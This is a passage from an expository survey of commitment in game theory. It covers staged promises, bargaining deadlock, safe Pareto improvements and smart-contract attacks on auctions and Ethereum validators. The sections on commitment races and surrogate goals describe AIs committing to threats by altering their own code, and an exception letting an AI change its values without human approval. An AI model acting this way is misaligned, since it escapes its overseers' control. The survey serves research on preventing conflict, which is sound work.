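2. Everyone sees the new promises, which add to the earlier ones and are permanent.
3. The players vote on whether to hold another round. If anyone votes against it, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

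In the last example, suppose the cap is 1. In each of six rounds, Row promises Column 1 more if both play B. Their payoffs from that outcome change as follows:

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's payoff | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Column's payoff | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the sixth round they stop and play B. If either player departs from the plan before then, they stop at once and both play A. This is a punishment equilibrium, meaning one that gives each player less than the plan does.

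A player cannot escape the punishment by making promises that stop it from being an equilibrium. When both are playing A, a player who switches alone loses 2, and the cap of 1 prevents anyone from covering that loss in a single round. For example, if Row promised Column 1 for switching to B, Column would still get −1 instead of 0. The others then refuse another round, so Row cannot promise more. The cap also rules out a sudden promise of 20 like the one in the Chicken example.

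After four rounds, both playing B is already an equilibrium, with payoffs of 6 and 1. If Row then refused to promise more, both players would do better by playing B than by carrying out the punishment. The punishment is still consistent with subgame perfection because neither player gains by abandoning it alone, but if the two could talk, they might well agree to skip it.

The paper uses this method to show that small commitments can support any division of the maximum total welfare that leaves everyone strictly better off. The result covers finite games with any number of players, provided the cap is small enough and small changes in payoffs can't destroy the Nash equilibrium the players start from. This requires that any action a player doesn't use be strictly worse than those it does use, and that the equilibrium probabilities shift only slightly when payoffs change slightly.

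In the Chicken example, both drivers randomise in one such equilibrium, with expected payoffs of about 0.15 for Row and 0 for Column. Staged promises can therefore support the best outcome, with its original payoffs of 1 and 2.

The next game shows why the starting equilibrium has to be robust:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 5, 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
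| Row plays B | 5, 0 | 9, 2 | 7, 1 |
| Row plays C | 0, 0 | 1, 7 | 6, 6 |

Both playing A is an equilibrium, though both players would prefer the outcome where they play C. But a player whose opponent plays A gets 5 from either A or B, so Row can break the tie by promising to burn a tiny amount if both play A. If Row also promises Column the same amount when Row plays A and Column plays B, no promise Column makes in that round can prevent B from becoming the best action for at least one of them. Row then stops the rounds and both play B, which gives Row at least 9 and Column about 2 instead of 5. If both playing A had given each player 5.5, no small promise could have broken the equilibrium, and the plan would have worked with any cap below 0.25.

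### Burning money

Players who can't pay each other can still achieve a lot by promising to burn money. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player can promise to burn at most 0.1 per round, and in each round both promise to burn another 0.1 if they defect while the other cooperates. After ten rounds, the payoff from defecting against a cooperator has fallen from 3 to 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout and serves as the punishment. Both players cooperate in the end, so they burn nothing.

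*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* proves that this works for any outcome that everyone strictly prefers to some Nash equilibrium, provided the cap is small enough. But burning can't compensate anyone, so in the game where Row gets 10 and Column gets −3 if both play B, Column would still prefer that they both play A. The number of rounds also grows in inverse proportion to the cap.

With either kind of promise, the players might not find the plan on their own, and they might disagree about how to divide the gain. The rounds could also create new inefficient equilibria. The paper spells out each plan and suggests that players could agree on a default division, such as an equal split. It also argues that the new equilibria can't be much worse than the old ones, because any player can stop after the first round, when the promises are still small. The paper acknowledges that none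 of this proves players will reach the best outcome. To support that claim, it relies on evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests agree.

### Promises between an adviser and a customer

Geffner's sender-receiver games show why the order of promises matters. One of them could describe the shopkeeper and customer mentioned earlier. The product is equally likely to be sound or faulty, and only the shopkeeper knows which. The table lists the shopkeeper's payoff first.

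| | Customer buys | Customer doesn't buy |
|---|---|---|
| Product is sound | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Product is faulty | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The shopkeeper always wants a sale, so the customer learns nothing from the advice. Buying gives the customer 2 on average and not buying gives 1, so the customer always buys. The shopkeeper gets 4, and total welfare is 6, the highest possible.

Suppose both make promises at the same time. The shopkeeper promises to burn 5 if the customer buys a faulty product, and the customer promises to burn 12 in the same case. The shopkeeper now prefers not to sell faulty products and gives honest advice, which the customer follows. Nobody burns anything, but total welfare falls to 5, with the shopkeeper getting 2 and the customer 3.

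Neither the shopkeeper nor the customer can gain by changing its promise if the customer would respond by ignoring the advice. Because the customer has promised to burn 12, it would expect −4 from buying and 1 from not buying if it ignored the advice. The shopkeeper would have to pay the customer 5 on average to make it buy, but earns only 4 from a sale. If the customer dropped its promise, it would go back to always buying and get 2 instead of 3.

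If the shopkeeper makes its promises first, total welfare is 6 in every equilibrium. The shopkeeper can protect itself by promising to burn money so that it wants the same decision whatever it knows. The customer then learns nothing from the advice and makes the same decision every time. If necessary, the shopkeeper pays the customer to choose the fixed decision that is best for total welfare, which here is to buy.

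If the customer goes first, total welfare can still be 6, but it can also fall to 2. In that equilibrium, the shopkeeper gets nothing, the customer gets 2, and they destroy the rest of their gain from honest advice.

In another of Geffner's examples, it is better for the customer to go first. There are two equally likely situations and two decisions. In one situation, the first decision gives the adviser 3 and the second gives the customer 2. The decisions swap roles in the other situation. Total welfare is highest, at 3, if the customer always makes the decision the adviser prefers. Making the same decision in both situations gives 2.5 on average.

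Geffner proved that no equilibrium does better than 2.5 if the adviser goes first or if both make promises at once. If the customer goes first, it can promise to burn a large sum whenever it makes the decision the adviser doesn't want. Any fixed decision would then be very expensive for the customer, so the adviser can't profit by making its advice useless. The customer follows the advice, and the adviser pays it 1 for doing so, which leaves the adviser with 2.

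The table gives total welfare in the two examples.

| Who makes promises | Shop, worst equilibrium | Shop, best equilibrium | Opposed interests, worst | Opposed interests, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Both at once | 5 or less | 6 | 2.5 or less | 2.5 |
| Adviser first | 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Customer first | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 3 |

A designer who fears a bad equilibrium should let the adviser go first, and one who can steer the players towards a good equilibrium should let the customer go first.

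Working out which promises to make can also be hard. When there are only two possible decisions and only one side can make promises, a simple calculation finds the customer's best promise, assuming a favourable equilibrium. Finding the adviser's best promise is NP-hard, because the adviser has to choose the situations in which to give up its preferred decision, which is like choosing which items to fit into a bag. The problem becomes easy if the adviser can publicly commit to a lottery over promises and privately see which one it has drawn.

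### Offers in the laboratory

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested side payments with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. In each of nine sessions, 16 participants played one of three prisoner's dilemmas 25 times, with partners who changed at random within groups of four. In two of the three sessions for each game, each player first offered to pay the other a whole number of cents for cooperating, and saw the other's offer before choosing whether to cooperate. In the third session, players could not make offers.

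| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs if both cooperate | 40, 52 | 32, 52 | 44, 36 |
| Payoffs if only the first player cooperates | 8, 60 | 4, 60 | 8, 44 |
| Payoffs if only the second player cooperates | 52, 8 | 40, 8 | 52, 0 |
| Payoffs if both defect | 28, 24 | 20, 24 | 32, 28 |
| Cooperation rate without offers | 15.8% | 17.5% | 10.8% |
| Cooperation rate with offers | 53.9% | 68.1% | 42.9% |

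Offers roughly tripled or quadrupled the cooperation rate. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, the rate nearly doubled, from 26% to 50%.

Suppose in Game 1 the first player offers 12 and the second offers 16. If both cooperate, they get 44 and 48, and neither gains by defecting alone. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so each has to trust the other to cooperate. About two thirds of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

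Charness and colleagues also identified the pairs of offers that are consistent with cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole game, including the choice of offers. After such offers, both players cooperated only 54% of the time in Game 1, 60% in Game 2 and 29% in Game 3. The theory predicts that both players always cooperate after these offers in Games 1 and 2. In Game 3 it also allows mutual defection unless one of the offers is above 16, and neither offer was that large in more than three quarters of the Game 3 pairs.

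Players cooperated less when an offer only just covered what they could gain by defecting. They cooperated most when the two offers were equal, although there is no theoretical reason for equality to matter.

The results are consistent with Jackson and Wilkie's theorem, because all three games are of the kind in which side payments can support cooperation. In each game, both players gain less by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. In Game 1, for example, the first player gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator and 20 against a defector.

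But the experiment doesn't test Jackson and Wilkie's prediction that cooperation will fail in steeper dilemmas. Its participants also had fewer options than the players in their model. They could offer money only for the other's cooperation, so they couldn't cancel an offer by promising to return the money. Under this restriction, offers of 2 each can support mutual contribution even in the steeper dilemma, so limiting what players can promise may help them. It may also help firms at their customers' expense, and Charness and colleagues warn that competitors could use such payments to collude.

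## Incompatible demands made by commitment

Schelling's house buyer wins by binding himself to a price while the seller remains free. If the seller has also made a large bet that she won't accept less than $19,000, no sale is possible, although both would have gained from one. Economists have asked whether rational bargainers who foresee this would still fail to agree.

### Why rational bargainers can deadlock

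Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of the problem in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) gives a simpler version. Two players have 100 units to divide, and they announce their demands at the same time. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded plus half of anything left over. If they add up to more, each player privately learns what it would cost to back down. With probability q, the cost is more than the whole 100, so the player is stuck with its demand. Otherwise the cost is zero. A politician who makes a public demand, for example, may not know in advance how much voters would punish a retreat.

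Each player then holds out or gives way. If only one gives way, that player gets what the other's demand leaves. If both give way, each gets what the other offered plus half of the remainder. If both hold out, they get nothing.

Suppose q is one fifth, and each player can demand 50 or 60. A player that can back down then does at least as well by giving way as by holding out. If one demands 60 and the other 50, the results are:

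| | Probability | Player demanding 60 | Player demanding 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is stuck | 64% | 55 | 45 |
| Only the player demanding 60 is stuck | 16% | 60 | 40 |
| Only the player demanding 50 is stuck | 16% | 50 | 50 |
| Both are stuck | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 52.8 | 43.2 |

Demanding 60 is therefore better than settling for an equal split. But the other player can then raise its average from 43.2 to 48 by demanding 60 too. The two then deadlock 4% of the time, so each averages 48 instead of 50, and both are worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

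Dutta proved that when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of deadlock. Deadlock is also possible in equilibrium when q is higher. If q is 90%, for example, both players might demand 95. They would get nothing 81% of the time, and each would expect only 9.5, but that is more than the 5 a player would get by conceding at the start.

Deadlock can be even more likely if commitments never fail. *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007) studies bargainers who can make irrevocable commitments at a small cost. In a simplified version, each player either pays 1 to commit to demanding all 100, or waits. If neither commits, they get 50 each. If only one commits, that player gets all 100, and there are two such equilibria, one for each player. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player commits 98% of the time, so they deadlock 96% of the time and each expects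 a payoff of 1. With a lower cost, players commit more often, so deadlock becomes more likely.

### What makes deadlock less likely

These results depend on how hard it is to back down. Dutta also considered players who face the same cost of backing down and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to do so. The cost can be anything from zero to more than the whole amount. These players never deadlock. A greedy demand gives the other player little reason to back down, so the greedier player has to, and each player therefore wants to demand less than the other.

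Commitments may also wear off. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models players who start with incompatible demands but reach a deal once one player's commitment lapses. The deal is more equal when commitments lapse more quickly.

With more than two parties, the efficiency of bargaining depends on the voting rule. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) found that if everyone must agree, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay, and the delay gets worse as the number of parties grows. If a deal can pass with less than unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, because the others can leave out anyone who demands too much. But a majority may also pass decisions that harm the people it outvotes. This risk is the main reason for requiring unanimity, and Miettinen and Vanberg did not include it in their model.

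In the laboratory, people who could commit did better than these models might suggest. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which one player proposed how to divide €12 and the other accepted or rejected the offer. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. Without commitments, responders often rejected low offers. When both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share, most chose about half, and in the later rounds almost no money was wasted. However, these players knew that their commitments would hold, and an equal split was an obvious compromise, which many real disputes lack.

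### Commitment races

In these models, everyone commits at a fixed time. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who can choose when to commit may do so too early, which could be especially dangerous for advanced AI systems.

An agent that cares only about the expected consequences of its actions, and not about how a situation arose, will threaten anyone who is likely to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, even one made only because the other side expected it to give in. An agent can therefore gain a great deal by committing first.

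Who commits first depends on what each agent knows about the other's commitment when it makes its own, not necessarily on who acts earlier. Learning about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, which gives agents a reason to commit before they have learned or thought much.

Two agents that do this may commit themselves to incompatible demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs each design a successor that will insist on 60% of some resource. If verifying what the other has done takes time, both may commit before finding out. Each could instead insist on 60% only if the other hasn't made an incompatible commitment. But the other could exploit this by demanding more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

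Even agents that only want to resist bullying could end up at war. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI commits to the solution that favours it, they demand about 117 units in total.

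One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee such disasters and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that they would all benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit before they are wise enough to see the problem.

Others point out that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its own code, and that such a commitment might be easier to verify. Some AIs might also be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to worry about their reputation. Besides, people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially where there is no authority to stop them.

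A third objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into commitments would fall for many other bad arguments for acting quickly, and so wouldn't be capable enough to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't rely on it.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. The bargaining models support part of the argument, since they show that rational players may risk deadlock. But they don't show that agents would commit before thinking. Whether agents would do so depends on how much they could gain by learning more first.

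### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed a way to make conflict less harmful without deciding who should get what. In its main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's parliament appoints a delegate, who chooses whether to demand or yield the desert and whether to raise an army.

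| | Bobbesia demands, armed | Bobbesia yields, armed | Bobbesia demands, unarmed | Bobbesia yields, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, armed | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland yields, armed | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields, unarmed | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both delegates will raise one. They then face a game like Chicken, in which war breaks out if both make demands. The parliaments might like to agree on a peaceful division in advance, but no division will satisfy both if each expects its own delegate to get 2.

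Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the parliaments instead tell their delegates not to raise armies, and reward them as if two unarmed demands were as bad as a war:

| | Bobbesia's delegate demands | Bobbesia's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland's delegate demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland's delegate yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

For the delegates, this is the same game as the armed one, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each country gets what it would have got anyway. This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no player worse off however the delegates would have played the original game.

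The artificial rewards are essential. If the parliaments banned armies but rewarded the delegates according to the countries' real payoffs, demanding would always be better than yielding. Both delegates would demand and each country would get 1, so a country that would otherwise have got 2 would be worse off.

The parliaments don't need to know how likely war is, but the size of the gain from the new instructions depends on it. In the symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each delegate demands the desert one time in four, so war occurs one time in sixteen and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. With the new instructions, each country's expected payoff is 1, so total welfare rises from 1.5 to 2.

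### What the delegates must do

The argument assumes that the delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that always gives a lower payoff than some other action, and that removing such actions doesn't affect their other choices. This assumption might not hold if the delegates could make further commitments of their own.

The other assumption is that once all such actions are gone, the delegates play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the actions and the scales used to measure each player's payoffs. A critic might object that names matter, since people often coordinate on an option that stands out. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that any context that affects the delegates' choices should be part of the description of the game.

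Each parliament must also make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would get −5. As with Tennenholtz's programs, each parliament can tell its delegate to play the modified game if the other parliament's instruction is identical, and the original game otherwise. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that such instructions can form an equilibrium, provided the modified game gives each player at least its security level.

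If each parliament can choose only between this instruction and leaving its delegate free, neither can end up worse off than if nobody had committed. Broader commitment spaces lack this protection. If the parliaments could also bind their delegates to demand the desert with an army, both might do so simultaneously and make war certain.

However, this method protects only the players. Two firms could use it to avoid a price war at their customers' expense. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to any preferences over outcomes, so a designer could in principle also require that outsiders be no worse off.

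### Improvements without delegates

Players who act for themselves know their real payoffs, so artificial rewards won't work on them. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) has them play a token game instead. Each player first commits to how they will act for each pair of moves, then secretly writes down a move.

The example is a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose to concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But 8 is the highest total payoff available, so both players can gain if player 2 concedes and player 1 compensates them.

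| Moves written down | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 goes straight | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 goes straight | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only player 1 writes "straight", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the token game is isomorphic to Chicken and the players should write down the moves they would have made in Chicken.

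If both players write "straight", a lottery decides whether they crash, with probability 5/12, or both swerve. They can't rule out the crash entirely, because going straight would then be less risky and they might play differently. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

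### Choosing among several improvements

A game may have several safe improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia could replace war with any peaceful outcome. Aliceland would prefer the one that gives it 2 and Bobbesia nothing, while Bobbesia would prefer the reverse. Both outcomes are better than war for both countries, but if each insists on its favourite, their demands are again incompatible.

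Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a player can avoid this dispute by accepting whichever improvement the other side wants, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. That player still gains if it prefers the new outcome to war. In a symmetric game, the players might also settle on a symmetric improvement.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't require the players to agree on one improvement. The players submit programs that first bargain as they would anyway. If the result is inefficient, the programs try to renegotiate. Each names a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and if the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap.

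DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that if players' beliefs meet mild conditions, they will always be willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee each player the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Suppose two countries are dividing land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 40 and gain them nothing. Every division of the land is efficient, including giving it all to one country, so each country is guaranteed 0 rather than the −40 it would get from war. Renegotiation can't guarantee a country more than it would get by conceding all the land.

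The argument assumes that neither player will punish the other for accepting more outcomes. This is questionable if a player accepts them unconditionally, because the other could then respond by accepting fewer. A player may therefore need to make accepting the extra outcomes conditional on the other not responding by accepting fewer.

### Whether each side would adopt one

An improvement that is safe once the demands are fixed may encourage players to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

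In the desert example, suppose Bobbesia's delegate still demands the desert one time in four, but Aliceland secretly tells its delegate always to demand it. In the armed game, Aliceland would gain nothing, because the risk of war would cancel out the benefit. In the unarmed game, Aliceland's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.75, while Bobbesia's falls to 0.25, which is less than the 0.75 it would expect without the improvement. If Bobbesia foresees this, it will refuse to take part.

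Each side therefore needs evidence that the other hasn't raised its demands. The Center is considering two tests. One is whether a player would make the same demands if its opponent refused to take part, and the other is whether its demands depend on expecting the opponent to take part. The Center hasn't settled which test opponents would insist on.

It may also matter whether players adopt an improvement before they decide what to demand. One of the Center's proposals is for an AI that might face threats to adopt a surrogate goal. The AI comes to care about something harmless as much as about what it originally valued, and gives in to threats against either equally often. An opponent can then threaten the harmless thing instead, and carrying out that threat does less damage. An AI that decides how to bargain after adopting the surrogate goal still has something to lose from a threat, but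 one that decides beforehand may bargain more recklessly because it expects any threat to be harmless.

Oesterheld has pointed out another gap in the theory. A safe improvement is better than the players' default strategies, but a player might do better still with a third strategy. For example, Aliceland might prefer the modified game to the original, but prefer even more to commit to demanding the desert.

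The Center expects that advanced AIs would probably use safe improvements without special encouragement. It worries mainly that the AIs or their developers will rule them out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left nobody to approve it. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

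## Buyers in an auction who can deploy smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out automatically, and normally nobody can alter it once it is deployed. Schelling's house buyer had to worry that the seller would pay the third party to cancel the bet, but nobody can bribe a program. Anyone can read a smart contract, so one contract can respond to another, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

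### Contracts in a fixed order

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, draw a game as a tree whose branches are the players' possible moves. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches. The players deploy their contracts in a fixed order before the game begins. Each player sees the earlier contracts before choosing their own, but an earlier contract can contain conditions that depend on later ones.

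If only one player can deploy a contract, that player becomes a Stackelberg leader. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) give the example of a player who owns a coin and can either keep it or hand it to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without contracts, the second player's threat to trigger it is not credible, so the owner keeps the coin. If the second player can deploy a contract that triggers annihilation unless the coin is handed over, the owner hands it over.

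If both players can deploy contracts, the outcome depends on who goes first. An owner who goes first can commit to keeping the coin whatever happens. The other player would then only destroy itself by committing to the threat, so the owner keeps the coin.

With two contracts, the first player can also commit to a different response for each contract the second might deploy. Economists call this a reverse Stackelberg game. A single contract doesn't help in the usual prisoner's dilemma, but with two, Row can commit to cooperate if Column's contract commits Column to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Column then gets 2 by committing to cooperate and at most 1 by doing anything else, so both cooperate.

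Being able to deploy the first contract never hurts a player, who could always deploy one that rules out none of their moves, but it can hurt all the other players.

### Three buyers and two items

*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies this model to auctions. Suppose a seller has two identical items and three buyers each want one. Buyer 1 values an item at 6, buyer 2 at 8 and buyer 3 at 10, and all three know these values. The two highest bidders each get an item and pay what they bid.

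Without contracts, buyers 2 and 3 each bid just over 6, the most that buyer 1 would pay, so the seller earns about 12. The items go to the two buyers who value them most, and are worth a total of 18 to them.

Suppose buyer 3 is the first to deploy a contract. The contract commits buyer 3 to bid 0.02 if both other buyers deploy contracts that bind them to bid 0.01, and to bid just over 6 otherwise. If they comply, buyer 3 gets an item for almost nothing. The other two tie, so each has an even chance of getting the second item for 0.01.

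Buyers 1 and 2 both have a reason to comply. Buyer 1 would get nothing in the ordinary auction but expects about 3 from the lottery, and Buyer 2 expects about 4 instead of 2. Buyer 3 gets almost 10 instead of 4, and the seller earns 0.03.

The threat works only if everyone returns to the ordinary auction when buyer 2 refuses, with buyer 1 again bidding up to 6. But the contract printed in the paper makes a buyer in buyer 1's position bid nothing after a refusal, so buyer 2 could refuse and take the second item for almost nothing.

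Buyers 1 and 2 could lead in the same way. The table ignores the tiny bids.

| Who leads | Buyer 1's payoff | Buyer 2's payoff | Buyer 3's payoff | Seller's revenue | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| Buyer 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| Buyer 2 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Buyer 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 15 |

Every buyer gains in this example, whoever leads, but with other values a buyer can lose. If the values were 3, 6 and 9, buyer 1 could lead by threatening to bid just over 6, twice what the item is worth to it. Buyer 3 would get only 3 by refusing, so it would accept a lottery worth 4.5, which is less than the 6 it would have got without contracts.

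### When the other buyers comply

Suppose n buyers compete for m items, and the leader's contract gives an item for almost nothing to k of the buyers, including the leader. The other n − k buyers enter a lottery for the remaining m − k items. Let w be the price in the ordinary auction, which is the highest value among the buyers who would lose it. A buyer with value v prefers the lottery if

v(m − k)/(n − k) > v − w

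or in other words if

v/w < (n − k)/(n − m)

In the first example, the limit is 2, and buyer 2's ratio is 8/6. If buyer 2 valued an item at 13, it would expect 6.5 from the lottery and 7 from the auction, so it would refuse the lottery. In a larger auction, the leader could persuade such a buyer to join by offering it one of the guaranteed items. The leader can also allow for some buyers who don't know about the contract and bid as usual.

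The buyers' values therefore have to be fairly similar. There also can't be too many buyers for each item, because that makes the lottery harder to win. Landis and Schwartzbach calculated that in large auctions with values spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a leader can almost certainly find a contract that works if buyers outnumber items by less than 53%. Evenly spread values are a borderline case, though. For example, with values of 3, 6 and 9 and buyer 3 leading, buyer 2 would expect 3 from either the lottery or the auction. Buyers who dislike risk are also harder to persuade.

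The same method works in second-price auctions and in the auctions that blockchains use to sell space for transactions. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, users pay a base fee, which the network destroys, and a tip to whoever assembles the next block of transactions. The contract would eliminate most of the tips.

Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that lotteries might be better than auctions for this purpose when users' values are similar. But their measure of welfare counts only the buyers, whose combined payoff rises from 6 to 17 when buyer 3 leads. The seller loses 12, slightly more than the 11 the buyers gain. If blockchains depended on tips to pay the people who maintain them, the users might eventually lose too.

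### A seller who takes the whole surplus

Contracts can also favour a seller. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) describes vendors along a boardwalk who sell identical popsicles. A customer values a popsicle at 1, but loses, say, 10% of any gain for each vendor they walk past. Without contracts, the first vendor can charge only 0.10, because the second would sell for nothing. The customer gains 0.90.

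Suppose the vendors deploy contracts in order, followed by the customer. The first vendor commits to giving its popsicles away if any other vendor commits to a price below 1. Undercutting is then pointless, so the others may as well charge 1. If they do, the first vendor also demands 1, which the customer must commit to paying directly. The customer can't do better anywhere else, so it pays and gains nothing.

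The customer can deploy a contract too, but this doesn't help because the customer's turn comes last. The total welfare of the customer and the vendors is still 1, but the first vendor now gets all of it.

The other vendors get nothing whether or not they comply, so their compliance is fragile. The first vendor could strengthen it by promising a small payment to one of them, chosen at random, and by leaving the customer a tiny gain.

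### Games that contracts cannot change

In the paper with the coin example, Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy contracts, regardless of the order in which they do so. They compare two systems that hold a buyer's money until the seller delivers, and find that only one is resilient.

In the first system, both sides pay a deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, a program checks whether the seller sent the right item, and a buyer who has lied loses its deposit. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the buyer, the price is 5 and the deposit is 3. A seller who commits first can commit to sending the item only if the buyer commits to disputing the delivery. The buyer then loses its deposit and gets 2 instead of 5, but it would get nothing if it refused.

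However, the seller gains nothing from this, and the result assumes that a player indifferent between two outcomes prefers the one worse for the other player. The result is therefore a weaker warning than the auction, where the leader gains a great deal.

The second system uses an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute might cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to demand one.

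Landis and Schwartzbach proved that if a game is resilient when a certain number of players can deploy contracts, it is also resilient when fewer can. The reverse isn't true. In the prisoner's dilemma, one contract can't change the outcome but two can improve it, so resilience can preserve bad outcomes as well as good ones.

The theorem also means that giving one more player a contract can't restore a game's resilience if that player commits last. In one of the paper's examples, one player uses a threat to force a second into a move that leaves both the second player and a third worse off. The third player can defeat this threat by committing first to a counter-threat. If it commits last, it already knows it would have to carry out the counter-threat, so the others don't expect it to make one.

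Checking whether a game is resilient is easy if it has two players who see every move. With three players who can't see all the moves, the problem is NP-hard, even if only one player can deploy a contract. With an unlimited number of players, it is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder. The designer of a large market may therefore have no practical way to check whether contracts could disrupt it.

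### How realistic the attacks are

The auction and the boardwalk are theoretical cases. In 2024 Landis and Schwartzbach thought nobody could yet carry out the boardwalk attack, partly because blockchains limit what contracts can compute. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach 2023) gives ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, as a real example of an automated threat. The paper also mentions that a blockchain's users once undid what a contract had done. In 2016 an attacker took about $60 million from an investment fund called The DAO, and Ethereum's users changed its software to reverse the loss.

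*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas and colleagues, 2024) looks more closely at what would make such threats credible among the validators who maintain Ethereum. Every 12 seconds one validator proposes a block, and a committee votes on which block is the latest. Voters get their full reward only if the next block includes their votes and they voted for the block that it builds on. The next proposer can therefore threaten to leave out the vote of anyone who backs the new block instead of the one before it. If fewer than 40% of the committee vote for the new block, the next proposer can replace it and take the profits from its transactions.

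A voter who obeys the attacker gets the reward if the attack succeeds. If it fails, nobody gets the reward, so obeying is never worse than disobeying. Both success and failure are equilibria. But if the attacker also threatens to leave disobedient voters out of a later block, obeying is always strictly better, and success is the only equilibrium.

However, the proposer earns money for each vote it includes, so the threat isn't credible unless breaking it would cost the proposer more than it would earn by including the votes. Sarenche and colleagues suggest that the proposer could deposit collateral in a contract that destroys it if the proposer breaks its word. Some services let validators use money they have already deposited with Ethereum as collateral, which would make this cheaper. The researchers estimated that a successful attack would earn about €170. They proposed letting a committee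 decide which votes deserve a reward, so that no single proposer could make the threat.

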